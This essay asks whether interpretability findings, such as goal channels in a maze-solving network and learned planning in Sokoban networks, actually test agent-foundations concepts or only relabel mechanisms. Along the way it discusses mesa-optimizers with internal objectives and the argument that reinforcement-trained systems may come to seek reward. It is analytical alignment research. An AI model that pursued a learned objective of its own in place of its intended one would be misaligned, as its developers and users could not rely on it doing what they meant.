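# Do interpretability findings confirm agent-foundations concepts or only rename mechanisms?

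## Background: theories of agency and methods for looking inside networks

Agent foundations is theoretical research that tries to define agents, goals, optimisation and related notions precisely. Its main purpose is AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the ends that people intend for them. It began with definitions and proofs about idealised agents. Interpretability research began with trained neural networks, and tries to explain what a network does by examining its weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and its activations (the numbers it computes from a particular input). The two fields now share a good deal of vocabulary. For example, interpretability researchers report "goals" and "search" inside networks, terms that theorists had already been trying to define.

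### What agent foundations studies

*Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) set out an early agenda for the field at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It dealt with AI more capable than any person, and no such system existed to inspect. MIRI said it started with theory because researchers knew little about how such systems would work, which made the basic concepts the most useful thing to develop. Soares and Fallenstein thought that theorists could state in advance exactly what problem a system should solve, but could explain why a particular system solves it only once that system existed.

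Soares and Fallenstein illustrated the point with chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because no move necessarily follows from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an idealised solution, a tree of possible moves and replies that a program explores by backtracking. Nobody can build the full tree, but without the description a programmer would find it hard to justify confidence in any practical shortcut. With it, an inspector also knows to look inside a chess program for positions that the program generates, scores and compares. Soares and Fallenstein granted that application has come before theory in many fields, but they wanted theory first for agents because mistakes could kill people.

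The usual concepts of agency fit real agents poorly. In standard theory, an agent has a set of actions a and a function f that scores the outcome of each, and it chooses arg max f(a), the action with the highest score. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, point out that this suits a person playing a video game, who stands outside the game and affects it only through the controller. A real agent is part of its world and smaller than it, and its choice is also a fact about that world. If the agent can work out that it will not take action A, then the probability of any result B given A, which is P(A and B)/P(A), becomes 0/0, and the agent cannot score A. Demski and Garrabrant concluded from such problems that researchers are probably working with the wrong basic concepts of agency. They hoped that better ones would help future developers analyse the internal properties of their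 systems.

Demski and Garrabrant use "optimization" and "search" to describe the mesa-optimizer, a trained model that itself runs an optimization process, but they call both terms ambiguous. They apply them loosely to any algorithm that is "naturally interpreted" as spending a good deal of computation looking for something that scores highly on a given objective. This test depends on the interpreter's judgment, so two people could inspect the same network and disagree.

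Theorists also dispute whether any existing network could bear on their work. Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, sees no role for experiments in his own research. He wants to understand powerful agents that do not yet exist, and he holds that present models do not display the phenomenon he is studying. He compares his work to Alan Turing's theory of computation, which he doubts drew on experiments. A commenter objected that humans and current models are both agents to some degree and can both be studied, and that nobody should rely on a theory that explains nothing about either. If Altair is right, a finding inside a present-day network can neither support the theory nor count against it. That seems a serious drawback for a theory that is supposed to guide the inspection of later systems. Someone would also have to specify the threshold past which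 its concepts begin to apply.

### How interpretability produces a claim

People design the procedure that trains a network, but they do not choose what it learns. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) describes mechanistic interpretability as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) distinguishes two approaches. Researchers can take the network apart and ask what each component does, or they can start from a human concept and look for components that correspond to it. Only the first approach can reveal mechanisms that researchers were not already looking for and had no name for. For example, a small network that had learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) used a strategy based on Fourier transforms, which researchers understood only in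 retrospect.

A small maze-solving network with 3.5 million parameters is enough to illustrate the main methods. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied this network's policy, which is the rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. The network observes a maze and assigns a probability to each possible move. Another team had trained it on mazes where a piece of cheese always lay within the five-by-five block of squares at the top right. In later mazes, where the cheese could lie anywhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the top-right corner.

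About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of numbers. To test whether these contain information about the cheese's position, a researcher could train a probe, a small classifier that takes the activations as input and predicts a label, such as the square the cheese is in. If the probe does well on mazes it wasn't trained on, the position can be decoded from the activations. Mini and colleagues instead found by eye that the high values in 11 of the 128 channels moved with the cheese.

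A successful probe shows that information is present in a network, but not that the network uses it, and researchers have not always kept the two apart. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) lists several ways the literature interprets a high score: that the representation is of good quality, that the information is readable or extractable, and sometimes, in a much stronger claim, that the score reveals how the network performs its task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) sets a more careful standard, on which an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and the system can exploit the information. Its example is a translation model whose first hidden layer may carry information about the input language. If a probe can tell English from French from that layer, this is simple evidence that the layer carries the information and that the system can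 exploit it. The system may still not use the information, even if it could.

Probes can recover information that a model has no use for. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) compares language models trained on ordinary data with models trained on control data in which a given linguistic property was useless for the task. Probes recovered the property about equally well from both. This may be partly because pretrained word embeddings, the numerical codes for words that a model starts with, can carry the property before training on the task begins. *What do your logits know?* (2026) also cites earlier work in which probes recovered the right answer from language models whose output was wrong. Sharkey and colleagues therefore advise using probes only to generate hypotheses about which components matter.

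Activation patching tests such a hypothesis. The researcher runs the network on one input, replaces some of its activations with those it produced on another input, and checks whether the output changes. Mini and colleagues did this with the 11 channels in 200 mazes, at squares where the routes to the cheese and to the corner diverge. The most probable move changed in 40% of cases when the replacement activations came from a maze with the cheese elsewhere, and in 11% when they came from a different maze with the cheese in the same place. So the channels influence the decision, mostly through the position of the cheese. The 11% indicates that they also carry something else. The 60% of cases with no change are harder to interpret, because a new position for the cheese does not always require a new move, and other parts of the network may still have carried the old position.

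Steering changes activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction without retraining. Researchers often add a fixed vector to the activations. Mini and colleagues also tried a simpler edit, setting a single activation in one channel, out of 32,768 activations at that depth, to +5.5. The network often ignored the cheese and headed for the corresponding region of the maze, though not everywhere. They measured success by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the policy gave to each step of the direct path to the target square. In 13-by-13 mazes, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better than either edit. They inferred that the network contains other cheese-seeking mechanisms that they had not found.

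A steering result shows that editing a network's activations can change its behaviour. It is weaker evidence about what the network does without the edit, and in this case the researchers had tuned the edit's strength by hand on one maze. Patching gives better evidence about the unedited network because it inserts only values that the network has itself produced. Neither experiment settles whether the channels should be called goal representations, as Mini and colleagues call them. The channels demonstrably carry the location of the cheese, but a network trained to avoid cheese would need that information too. Sharkey and colleagues criticise the field for commonly treating hypotheses about components as conclusions. They propose testing whether such descriptions make good predictions about the network's behaviour.

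### Causal models and interventions

The difference between reading a quantity and changing it has an exact form in the theory of causal models. A structural causal model is a set of variables, each with an equation that determines its value from its direct causes and some random noise. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, give a minimal example with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares:

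- D is the mouse's decision to go left or right.
- X is the square where it ends up. The floor is icy, so X matches D with probability 0.75, and otherwise the mouse slips the other way.
- U is its utility, 1 if it gets the cheese and 0 if not. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1.

The causal arrows run D → X → U. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation, and leaves the other equations unchanged. The chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70 after the intervention do(D = right), and 0.30 after do(D = left).

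If a mouse always chooses right, an observer who learns only that it got the cheese should raise the probability that it stands on the right-hand square from 0.75 to 0.675/0.70, or about 0.96, so U carries information about X. But if the experimenter sets U to 1 by feeding the mouse by hand, the probability that it stands on the right stays at 0.75, because no arrow runs from U back to X. Like the observer, a probe could recover X from U with fair accuracy, even though changing U would not move the mouse. Patching and steering are interventions, so they can reveal an influence that a probe cannot.

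An experimenter can also intervene on the mechanism behind a variable, for example by changing the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1. Going left then gives a 0.70 chance of cheese, and going right gives 0.30. Whether the mouse changes its rule depends on whether it can learn about the new probability, for instance over repeated trials.

All this assumes a definite procedure for measuring and setting each variable, as Kenton and colleagues state explicitly. We can measure the mouse's position by looking and set it by moving the mouse, and we can read or set one activation in a network with a line of code. But "the network's goal" has no such procedure until someone specifies which activations matter and which of their values correspond to which goal, and until then we can't treat an experiment on the activations as an experiment on the goal.

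### Two views of what a goal is

Whether a goal must correspond to anything inside the system is disputed. The philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance does not require it. As Kenton and colleagues summarise this view, an agent is a system whose behaviour one can usefully understand as trying to optimise an objective. The test is whether ascribing the objective helps predict the behaviour. Mini and colleagues applied a similar test to their maze network before they looked inside. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, assuming that it would reach the cheese gave the right prediction 71.4% of the time. A statistical model that also used three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the point of choice, was right 82.4% of the time. On this basis, one can ascribe two goals to the network, along with conditions that favour one or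 the other, without examining its activations.

On the rival, internalist view, a goal is an internal state that causes the behaviour. Mini and colleagues take a similar view when they equate goals with "internal objectives", for a practical reason. In the training mazes, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top right" predicted nearly the same moves. Behaviour distinguished them only in new mazes, and for a system in real use that may be too late. A defender of the stance can answer that moves in new mazes are also behaviour, and that a good ascription of goals always had to predict them. Internalists also complain that the stance seems to count too many things as having goals. A rock that happens to fit a pipe exactly is optimal for blocking the water, and everything it does fits the description of a thing that aims to block it. The defender has to appeal to the word "usefully" and reply that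 ascribing a goal to the rock isn't useful, since ordinary physics predicts its behaviour just as well.

The two views differ on what interpretability would show about goals. The explainer *What is an agent?* takes the intentional stance to its limit, where an observer who could predict a person completely from the mechanism would not need to posit goals. Full success in interpretability would then make talk of goals unnecessary. For an internalist, the same success would show where the goals are, and a thorough search that found no such state would count against ascribing any. A follower of Dennett could still ascribe goals after that result, as long as doing so predicted behavior well.

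Researchers who report a "goal" in a network may therefore be relying on a probe, a patch or a steering vector, and may be assuming either account of what goals are. Some of the theorists' definitions are exact, while others leave readers to judge whether a network meets them. When researchers write that they have found search, a goal or an agent inside a network, have they tested a theory that could have failed, or given a theorist's name to a mechanism they would have found and described without it?

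## The relabeling charge and what would answer it

A finding validates a concept when the concept, as defined before anyone looked inside the network, implied something that could have been false but turned out to be true. Relabeling means giving a mechanism a name from a theory that neither predicted the mechanism nor adds anything to its description. Some findings fit neither definition, and a hypothetical example helps to classify them.

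A theorist proposes that every capable navigator has a "homing drive", by which she means whatever inside the navigator makes it head for its destination. Another team trains a small network to steer a toy boat to a buoy on a pond. The team finds eight activations from which a probe can read the buoy's bearing (its direction relative to the bow). When the researchers replace these activations with values from a run where the buoy was elsewhere, the boat turns toward that other place. The team announces that it has found a homing drive.

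This is relabeling. Any boat that reliably reaches buoys contains something that makes it head for them, so no inspection of the network could have counted against the theorist's claim. The name also adds no information to the plain description, which is that eight activations carry the buoy's bearing and influence the rudder.

Validation requires the theorist to have made her predictions before the experiment. Suppose she had predicted that a navigator trained on movable destinations has an internal state that encodes the destination's bearing, and that the boat will turn toward any bearing an experimenter writes into this state. Suppose she had also predicted that the state keeps the bearing for at least a minute after the destination disappears from view. The team covers the pond in fog, and a minute later the probe still reads the right bearing. A network that steered only by sight would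 have failed this test.

A finding can also make a vague concept precise. If the theorist had only her loose phrase, the team's paper might lead her to write the exact definition. Her concept would be better, and the team would deserve some of the credit. But because she wrote the definition to fit this boat, evidence for it would have to come from elsewhere, such as a different network.

A finding may also show that a concept needs revising. Suppose the exact definition came first, but in the fog the signal fades within ten seconds and the boat holds its last course. The theorist was wrong about the memory. She may decide that navigators store a heading rather than a destination, and look for an experiment that would distinguish the two. Researchers can make a vague concept precise, but they can show that a concept was wrong only if it was exact to begin with.

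### The charge in premises

The charge that interpretability researchers only relabel mechanisms has a simple structure:

1. When the researchers applied the theoretical term, it was loose enough to fit many different mechanisms.
2. They found the mechanism without help from the theory.
3. The name adds no prediction to the plain description of the mechanism.
4. So the finding does not support the theory.

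The conclusion is fairly narrow. The theory might still be true, and the finding might matter a great deal for other reasons.

Loose terms are the main weakness in the claim that a finding confirms a concept, because a term that fits almost any mechanism would have fitted whatever the researchers found. Independent discovery weakens the claim much less. If the theorist's exact definition was already in print, a team that found every property in it without having heard of it would give it better support than a team that went looking for those properties, since people who are looking for something may stop as soon as they see a match. If the term was loose, whether the theory inspired the search makes no difference to the evidence. Independent discovery does bear on whether theory has helped researchers decide where to look.

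The premise that the name adds no prediction can be true when a paper appears and false a year later. Someone who calls the eight activations a goal might later predict retargeting, meaning that changing them can make the boat competently pursue a different destination, even around obstacles. The plain description does not imply this. Researchers who then run the experiment are testing something they might not have thought of without the name.

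### From wishful mnemonics to alignment vocabulary

McDermott (1976) made a version of the charge in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, published in a newsletter for AI researchers. He objected that programmers would call a program's main loop UNDERSTAND, or a data structure GOAL, before showing that the program understood anything or had any goals. He called such names wishful mnemonics. Ireson-Paine, in a commentary with the same title, explains that they describe what the programmer would like the program to do instead of what it does. McDermott admitted to the habit himself.

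He proposed that the programmer rename the loop G0034 and then try to convince somebody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. Alternatively, the programmer could name the loop for what it does, for example NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER. This name makes explicit the theory that understanding consists of finding intersections in a network of nodes, so readers can judge whether the theory is plausible.

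An interpretability researcher can do the same by writing G0034 for "homing drive" throughout a paper and checking what readers lose. If the theorist had only her loose phrase, they lose nothing, but if she had the exact definition, they lose the reason for expecting the signal to survive the fog. McDermott's programmer, however, wrote the loop and knew what it did, and the name misled him only about whether what it did amounted to understanding. Nobody wrote the mechanism in a trained network, so a premature name may also discourage researchers from finding out what it does.

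Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, listed wishful mnemonics among four fallacies behind overconfident predictions about AI. She acknowledged that the researchers who built AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, know it has no goals in the way people do and use "goal" only as shorthand. But she argued that such shorthand can still mislead the public and unconsciously shape how experts think about their own systems. She made the same complaint about benchmarks named after reading comprehension or language understanding, which measured very limited versions of those skills and on which programs could often score well through statistical shortcuts. The names of probes can mislead in the same way. If researchers call a classifier a "goal probe", its accuracy looks like a measurement of goals, but it measures only how well the classifier recovers the labels they chose.

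One of Mitchell's examples suggests that a borrowed word can be useful if people take it seriously. She wrote that if a machine had learned something in the human sense, we would expect it to use what it had learned in different contexts. Researchers could check this implication of the word "learning", and they found that machines often could not do it. A subfield called transfer learning works on the problem.

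Critics within AI alignment have since made McDermott's complaint about their own field's vocabulary. The terms they question include "reward", "agent", "utility", "optimization pressure" and "mesa-objective", the objective that a mesa-optimizer pursues. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by scoring what it does, the reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the weights. But the word suggests something the system wants, so someone who forgets the technical meaning may conclude from the word alone that the trained system will seek reward. Some critics think that much of the case for AI accident risk depends on word games like this one. They also find it odd when researchers worry about "goal-directed optimizers" while admitting that they don't know exactly what those are.

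Theorists had already seen part of the problem. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the word "mesa-optimization" and hoped their framework would replace one based on "optimization daemons", a term with anthropomorphic connotations. They also warned against picturing a mesa-optimizer as a subagent inside the network. The critics nevertheless list the newer vocabulary alongside the older term.

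Many alignment researchers agree that the terms are suggestive but deny that the case for risk depends on them. In their view, if a bad inference relies on a loaded term, a critic should be able to replace the term with a longer, more neutral phrase and point to the step that fails. For example, some argue that a system trained by reinforcement may come to seek reward. Defenders say the argument still stands if "reward" is replaced with "whatever led to reinforcement during training". Critics reply that without the word "reward", it is harder to justify singling out this hypothesis about what the system will pursue.

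Other researchers doubt that definitions are the right remedy. People's intuitions about optimization pressure may be correct before anyone can define it, and a hasty definition will often fail to match their own usage. These researchers prefer to ask for a typical example and work through the argument with it. A related reply is that vague words mark real gaps in knowledge, and that replacing "agency" with "trained by reinforcement learning" gains precision by changing the subject. Sceptics respond that there may be no precise concept to find, as when someone declares that a dragon lives in a blank spot on a map and then tries to work out what a dragon is. The answer is that people can already describe today's AI agents quite well as pursuing goals, at least the goals in their instructions.

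These replies defend loose terms in arguments and early theory. They are a weaker defense when researchers report in an empirical paper that they have found what the term names. A typical example can convey what a theorist means by "search", but comparing a network to that example can fail only once someone has specified how the network must resemble it.

### Tests from philosophy and psychology

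Karl Popper held that a successful prediction supports a theory only if it was risky, meaning that people who did not hold the theory would have expected it to fail. Probability theory offers a rough way to express the idea, though Popper himself did not treat support as a probability. By Bayes' rule, a finding E multiplies the odds on a theory T by

P(E | T) / P(E | not T).

Suppose an observer gives the exact definition of the homing drive a 20% chance of being right about networks like the boat's, or odds of 0.25. She thinks the signal will survive the fog with probability 0.9 if the theory is right and 0.3 if it is wrong. If the signal survives, the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3, or 3, which raises the odds to 0.75 and the probability to about 43%. If the signal fades, the ratio is 0.1/0.7 and the probability falls to about 3%. For the loose phrase, both probabilities are 1, because something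 makes the boat head for the buoy whether or not the theory has any merit. The ratio is then 1, and the observer has no reason to change her mind.

By this test, even an exact prediction can give a theory almost no support. A network that steers toward a visible buoy has to take in the buoy's position somehow, so researchers would expect to find activations that encode its bearing with or without the theory. The theory faces a serious test only when fog hides the buoy.

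Popper's test seems to favour predictions made before the evidence. Imre Lakatos also wanted theories to predict new facts, but he came to accept that a known fact can count as new for a theory that was not designed to explain it. John Worrall developed this into the rule that a fact supports a theory only if it was not used to build the theory. The standard example is Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had known since 1859 to shift in a way that Newton's theory could not explain. Einstein's general relativity gave the right figure in 1915 without being adjusted to fit it, so the observation supported his theory even though it was already known.

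Suppose the boat team published its results in 2020, including the fog experiment, and the theorist wrote her exact definition in 2021. If she chose "at least a minute" because the boat's signal lasted that long, the boat result doesn't support her definition on this point. If she derived the minute from a general argument about how long destinations stay hidden during training, she can count the older result as support. Outsiders can rarely observe how she arrived at the definition, so they have to rely on publication dates and reference lists.

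Psychologists face a similar problem with traits such as anxiety, which nobody can observe directly. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), proposed that such a concept gets its meaning from a network of laws connecting it to other concepts and, at some points, to things people can measure. A psychologist validates a test of anxiety by checking many of these connections. A homing drive would need similar connections. For instance, boats with a stronger drive might keep a straighter course in a cross-current, and training with moving buoys might produce a stronger drive than training with fixed ones. Researchers would also want probing, patching and behaviour to give similar estimates of the drive's strength.

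Cronbach and Meehl's approach also shows why one failed prediction may settle little. If the signal fades in the fog, the theory may be wrong. But the network may also have moved the information to activations the probe missed, or the fog may have disturbed the network in some unrelated way. Researchers can test these explanations with further experiments. A theorist can also use them to excuse any failure, so she should say in advance which results she would accept as evidence against her theory. Cronbach and Meehl accepted that a concept may start out vague and become more precise as evidence accumulates, which makes their approach more lenient than Popper's toward young theories.

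### Who predicted planning, and when

Planning by neural networks is a good case for examining the premise of independent discovery, because both machine-learning researchers and alignment theorists wrote about it early:

- From 1990 to 2018, machine-learning researchers developed the idea that recurrent networks, which carry information from one step of computation to the next, could learn to plan without a built-in planning algorithm. Jürgen Schmidhuber published on it in 1990.
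- In 2016, two machine-learning teams described networks that they believed had learned to run a learning procedure of their own.
- By 2018, alignment theorists were discussing optimization daemons. Paul Christiano asked that year whether the smallest circuit that solves a problem could contain one.
- In January 2019, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, reported that general-purpose recurrent networks showed many of the behavioural signs of planning in puzzles such as Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes onto targets.
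- In June 2019, Hubinger and colleagues published their account of mesa-optimization.
- In April 2025, *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presented evidence of planning from inside a Sokoban network of the type that Guez and colleagues had introduced.

Guez and colleagues credited earlier machine-learning research and cited no alignment theory. They took what they called a behaviourist approach to planning, which avoids defining it by an agent's inner workings. Many definitions require explicit look-ahead with a model of the environment, but the researchers asked how to describe a network that had learned to imitate that process almost perfectly. Under their approach, an agent that plans should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data, and do better when it has extra time to think.

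Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, define an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Behaviour alone cannot establish whether a system meets this definition. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle, but a person, not the cap, searched through possible designs. Guez and colleagues measured only behaviour, so their results could suggest that a network was an optimizer in this sense but could not establish it.

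Hubinger and colleagues did predict where such search would tend to appear, and they supported the prediction with a simple model. Training has P bits of optimization power to spend, where each bit halves the set of remaining candidates. The environment contains N kinds of situation, and each needs a different policy. Training can spend its effort on ready-made responses, but then it has to divide that effort among all N situations. It can also spend f(x) bits on producing a network that performs x bits of search when it runs, and the network can devote all x bits to whatever situation it meets. Each situation therefore receives

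(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training selects the x that makes this largest. For an invented example, let P = 100 and f(x) = x². The best value of x is then N/2, up to a limit of 10, where the budget runs out. With two kinds of situation the best x is 1, with ten it is 5, and with twenty or more the whole budget goes into search. More varied tasks should therefore lead to more internal search.

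They also expected search to arise more easily in networks that can store intermediate results, such as recurrent ones. Sokoban networks fit these conditions well, since they are recurrent and face a huge variety of computer-generated levels in which a wrong move can make the puzzle unsolvable. But Hubinger and colleagues did not cite the January paper, and named the 2016 work as the closest existing research had come to producing mesa-optimizers. As far as the references show, they did not use the Sokoban results to build their argument. By Worrall's rule, they can therefore claim whatever support those results provide, even though the results came out five months earlier.

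The Sokoban results give the theory of mesa-optimization modest support. Machine-learning researchers already had their own reasons to expect recurrent networks to learn to plan, so the results were not very surprising even without the theory. Hubinger and colleagues also acknowledged that "optimizer" had no general and precise definition, which made it hard to judge whether a given model was one. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019, so a failure to find it in a Sokoban network would have been weak evidence against the theory.

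The 2025 research comes closer to testing their definition because it examined the network's internal representations. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* claims the first non-behavioural evidence that a model-free agent, meaning one without an explicit model of its environment, can learn to plan internally. It frames the question in terms of reinforcement learning, where people usually associate planning with systems that have such a model. Researchers can answer that question without the concept of a mesa-optimizer. By contrast, researchers who study in-context gradient descent, in which a language model seems to fit a rule to the examples in its prompt, have borrowed the term "mesa-optimizer" from alignment theory.

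The premise of independent discovery therefore holds for Guez and colleagues. But theorists were discussing learned optimizers before January 2019, so they did not just name what others had found. The two groups reached similar expectations largely by separate routes. The theorists' weakness was that they had not said precisely what would count as finding a learned optimizer.

### Agent foundations without experiments

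Some theorists do not claim support from interpretability findings. Altair sees no role for experiments in his own research in *Agent foundations*. He thinks that researchers already have enough information about agents but do not understand it, and he points out that cosmologists developed a precise theory of the universe's origin without being able to intervene on it.

When a commenter objected, Altair narrowed his claim. He said he had been describing only his current work, and that by "experiments" he had not meant all contact with reality. He wrote that he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality well enough. After more than three years he has no theory ready to check, and he would not be surprised to need a few more years. Once he has a theory that makes strong claims, he intends to work out concrete ways of applying it.

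This concedes a good deal to the relabeling charge. If the theory does not yet make strong claims, describing a finding in its vocabulary is not a success for the theory. But finding no search in a present-day network would not count against Altair either.

Commenters disputed whether theorists can wait. One, who had objected at length, suggested that computation may be unusual in having such a tidy theory. Another thought agents may be more like the complex systems that scientists have to observe and simulate. The first commenter's more basic objection was that people resemble the agents of theory only in some ways, and the same is probably true of AI systems. Theorists can prove what follows if a system is a certain kind of agent, but they need evidence about the system to know whether the proof applies to it.

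One participant in the discussion said they had already used Solomonoff induction to make a prediction about present models. Solomonoff induction is an idealised forecasting method that considers every computable hypothesis and gives more weight to simpler ones. The participant expected language models to be reasonably good, without extra training, at predicting data generated according to this ideal. Apparently they are, though the participant called the evidence very loose. Poor performance would have counted against using the theory to describe language models, so a prediction like this lacks the protection that Altair's position offers.

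## Internal search in networks trained on games

Board games and puzzles are good places to look for learned search because researchers know what a search algorithm would have to compute. They can also check a network's answer, because many positions have only one winning move. Since 2019, several teams have studied networks that play Sokoban or chess, and their results are evidence about whether a trained network can meet the theorists' definition of an optimizer.

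### The definition and its conditions

The definition of an optimizer from Hubinger and colleagues, an internal search for options that score highly on an explicitly represented objective, combines four conditions:

- Candidates: as it runs, the system generates several possible moves or plans.
- Evaluation: it scores the candidates.
- Selection: its output depends on which candidate scores best.
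- Explicit objective: something inside the system represents the standard behind the scores.

In symbols, the system computes arg max U(p) over the candidates p in a set C. An observer could describe almost any behaviour this way, but a network is a mesa-optimizer only if C, U and the comparison of scores all correspond to something inside it.

Suppose a program plays Sokoban perfectly by looking up every position in a table of best moves. Whoever filled in the table may have searched for those moves, but the program considers no alternatives, computes no scores and represents no objective, so it fails all four conditions. Hubinger and colleagues likewise hold that a model which learns the correct output for each input separately will never be a mesa-optimizer.

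The table is harder to classify if each row instead holds a score for each of the four possible moves and the program picks the highest. The program then has candidates, scores and a selection, although it does hardly any more work than before. Many game-playing networks end with a similar step, computing a number for every legal move and favouring the largest. Image classifiers do the same with labels, and Hubinger and colleagues say that such classifiers are not, in general, optimizers. So the evaluation condition must mean that the system works out something about a candidate's consequences while processing the position. The definition omits this qualification, so readers have to supply it and decide how much working out is enough.

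The bottle cap example comes from Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*, and Filan gives Abram Demski at least half the credit for it. Filan used it to argue against definitions on which a system optimizes for a goal if the goal is better achieved than it would be if the system were absent or randomly scrambled. A bottle cap meets such a definition, since the water would spill without it and a random rearrangement of its plastic would not keep the water in. But the cap generates and compares nothing, so it fails all four conditions above. Hubinger and colleagues add that even a bottle cap has a "behavioral objective", the objective that its behaviour appears to optimize, though this might be no more than behaving like a bottle cap. The mesa-objective, by contrast, is the one that a mesa-optimizer actually uses in its search.

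Filan later noticed that the definitions he had criticised can also exclude systems that do optimize. *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* borrows a thought experiment from the philosophy of moral responsibility, in which a person acts on her own decision but would have ended up doing the same thing even if she had decided otherwise. Suppose a chess program plays for a team, and a stronger program will take over if anyone removes or scrambles it. The team would win at least as often without the first program, so by these definitions it isn't optimizing for wins, even though it searches for winning moves. Such cases lead Filan towards the view that agency is a mechanical fact about how a system works.

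### Behavioural signs in Sokoban

DRC(3,3), a Sokoban-playing network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Its memory is a set of grids with the same layout as the board. After a billion steps of training on 10-by-10 levels with four boxes, it solved 99% of new levels from the easiest set.

DRC(3,3) has no built-in planning algorithm, yet it solved more levels than networks that do. A network whose structure mirrors tree search solved 57% of the levels, and one whose structure mirrors dynamic programming solved 56%. But an ordinary convolutional network with no recurrence solved 92%, and a larger feed-forward network solved 96%. A high solve rate is therefore weak evidence that DRC(3,3) does anything special.

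The benefit from extra thinking time is more informative. When researchers showed DRC(3,3) the first view of a level ten times before letting it act, its solve rate improved by 4.7%. A lookup table would gain nothing from this. The improvement indicates that the network keeps computing something useful, but it could be refining a single answer rather than comparing several.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained and released their own DRC(3,3) network. They found activations that predicted the network's actions about 50 steps ahead and influenced those actions. They also found that the network sometimes walks in circles at the start of a level. Training rewards this behavior, which gives the network more computation before it pushes a box.

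### Finding plans with probes

Bush, Chung and colleagues examined the internals of a network of this type in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. Their DRC(3,3) network had three layers of 32 channels each and trained on 8-by-8 boards for 250 million moves. They count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses actions influenced by those plans. These conditions are close to those for a mesa-optimizer, but they don't require an explicit objective.

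The researchers began with probes for two concepts chosen in advance. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never". The correct labels are known only after the episode ends, so a successful probe has to find information about the future. Each probe read only the 32 activations at its own square in one layer, yet it did far better than a probe that read the board itself. Letting it read the neighbouring squares too hardly helped. The network therefore stores information about a future push at the square where the push will happen. When they decoded every square at once, the predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

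Bush and colleagues then watched these routes form. Routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, often several at a time. In some levels the network first formed a short, blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one, or changed which box would go to which target. They call this suggestive of evaluation, but the evidence consists of examples. They also held the agent still for five steps at the start of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra passes through its layers. The probes predicted its later behaviour better after more passes. Search would be expected to improve a plan over time, but so would a process that gradually repairs a single plan.

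Finally, the researchers edited the plans. They built 400 levels with a short and a long route. In 200 the agent had to walk the route, and in the other 200 it had to push a box along it. Without edits, the network took the short route. The researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the squares on the short route, and a vector for the appropriate direction where the long route began. An edit succeeded only if the network then solved the level by the long route. Depending on the layer, this happened in 90% to 99% of the walking levels and 56% to 81% of the box levels. With vectors from untrained probes, it happened in 28% to 34% of the walking levels and 4% to 32% of the box levels.

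These results show that the plans influence what the network does. They provide less evidence about how it chooses between plans, because the researchers wrote the chosen plan into the network themselves. Bush and colleagues also compared 50 versions of the network saved during training. The more accurately probes could read the plans in a version, the more extra levels it tended to solve when given time to think. This is a correlation, but it connects the behavioural sign of planning with the internal one.

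### How the network extends and prunes a path

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues explained much of the process from the weights of the network released in 2024. That network also has 96 channels, 32 in each of three layers. They found that 59 of them, which they call path channels, store parts of a plan in a form people can read without a probe. For example, if a box will move down two squares and then right two, a "down" channel is active at the squares where it will move down, and a "right" channel at the squares where it will move right.

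The network builds a plan roughly as follows:

1. It activates path channels at a few squares around the boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, which it applies at every square, extend each path to neighbouring squares. Paths grow forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a path tends to turn only where it can't go on.
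3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same weights carry these back along the path and erase its last few steps, which leaves room for an alternative to grow.
4. Where two directions compete for the same square, each inhibits the other. The stronger one soon suppresses the weaker.

Several experiments support this account. When the researchers erased the information the path channels carried from one step to the next, the solve rate fell by 57.6%. It fell by 10.5% when they did the same to the other 37 channels, and by 41.3% when they did it to a random 37 of the path channels. In a level with two equally good routes, cutting the connections between "down" and "right" left both routes active, as the account implies. The researchers also multiplied the path-extending weights by 1.4, expecting this to stabilise longer paths. The network, which had trained only on 10-by-10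 boards, could then solve a 40-by-40 level. They found path-extending weights and the same kind of competition in four other networks they had trained independently.

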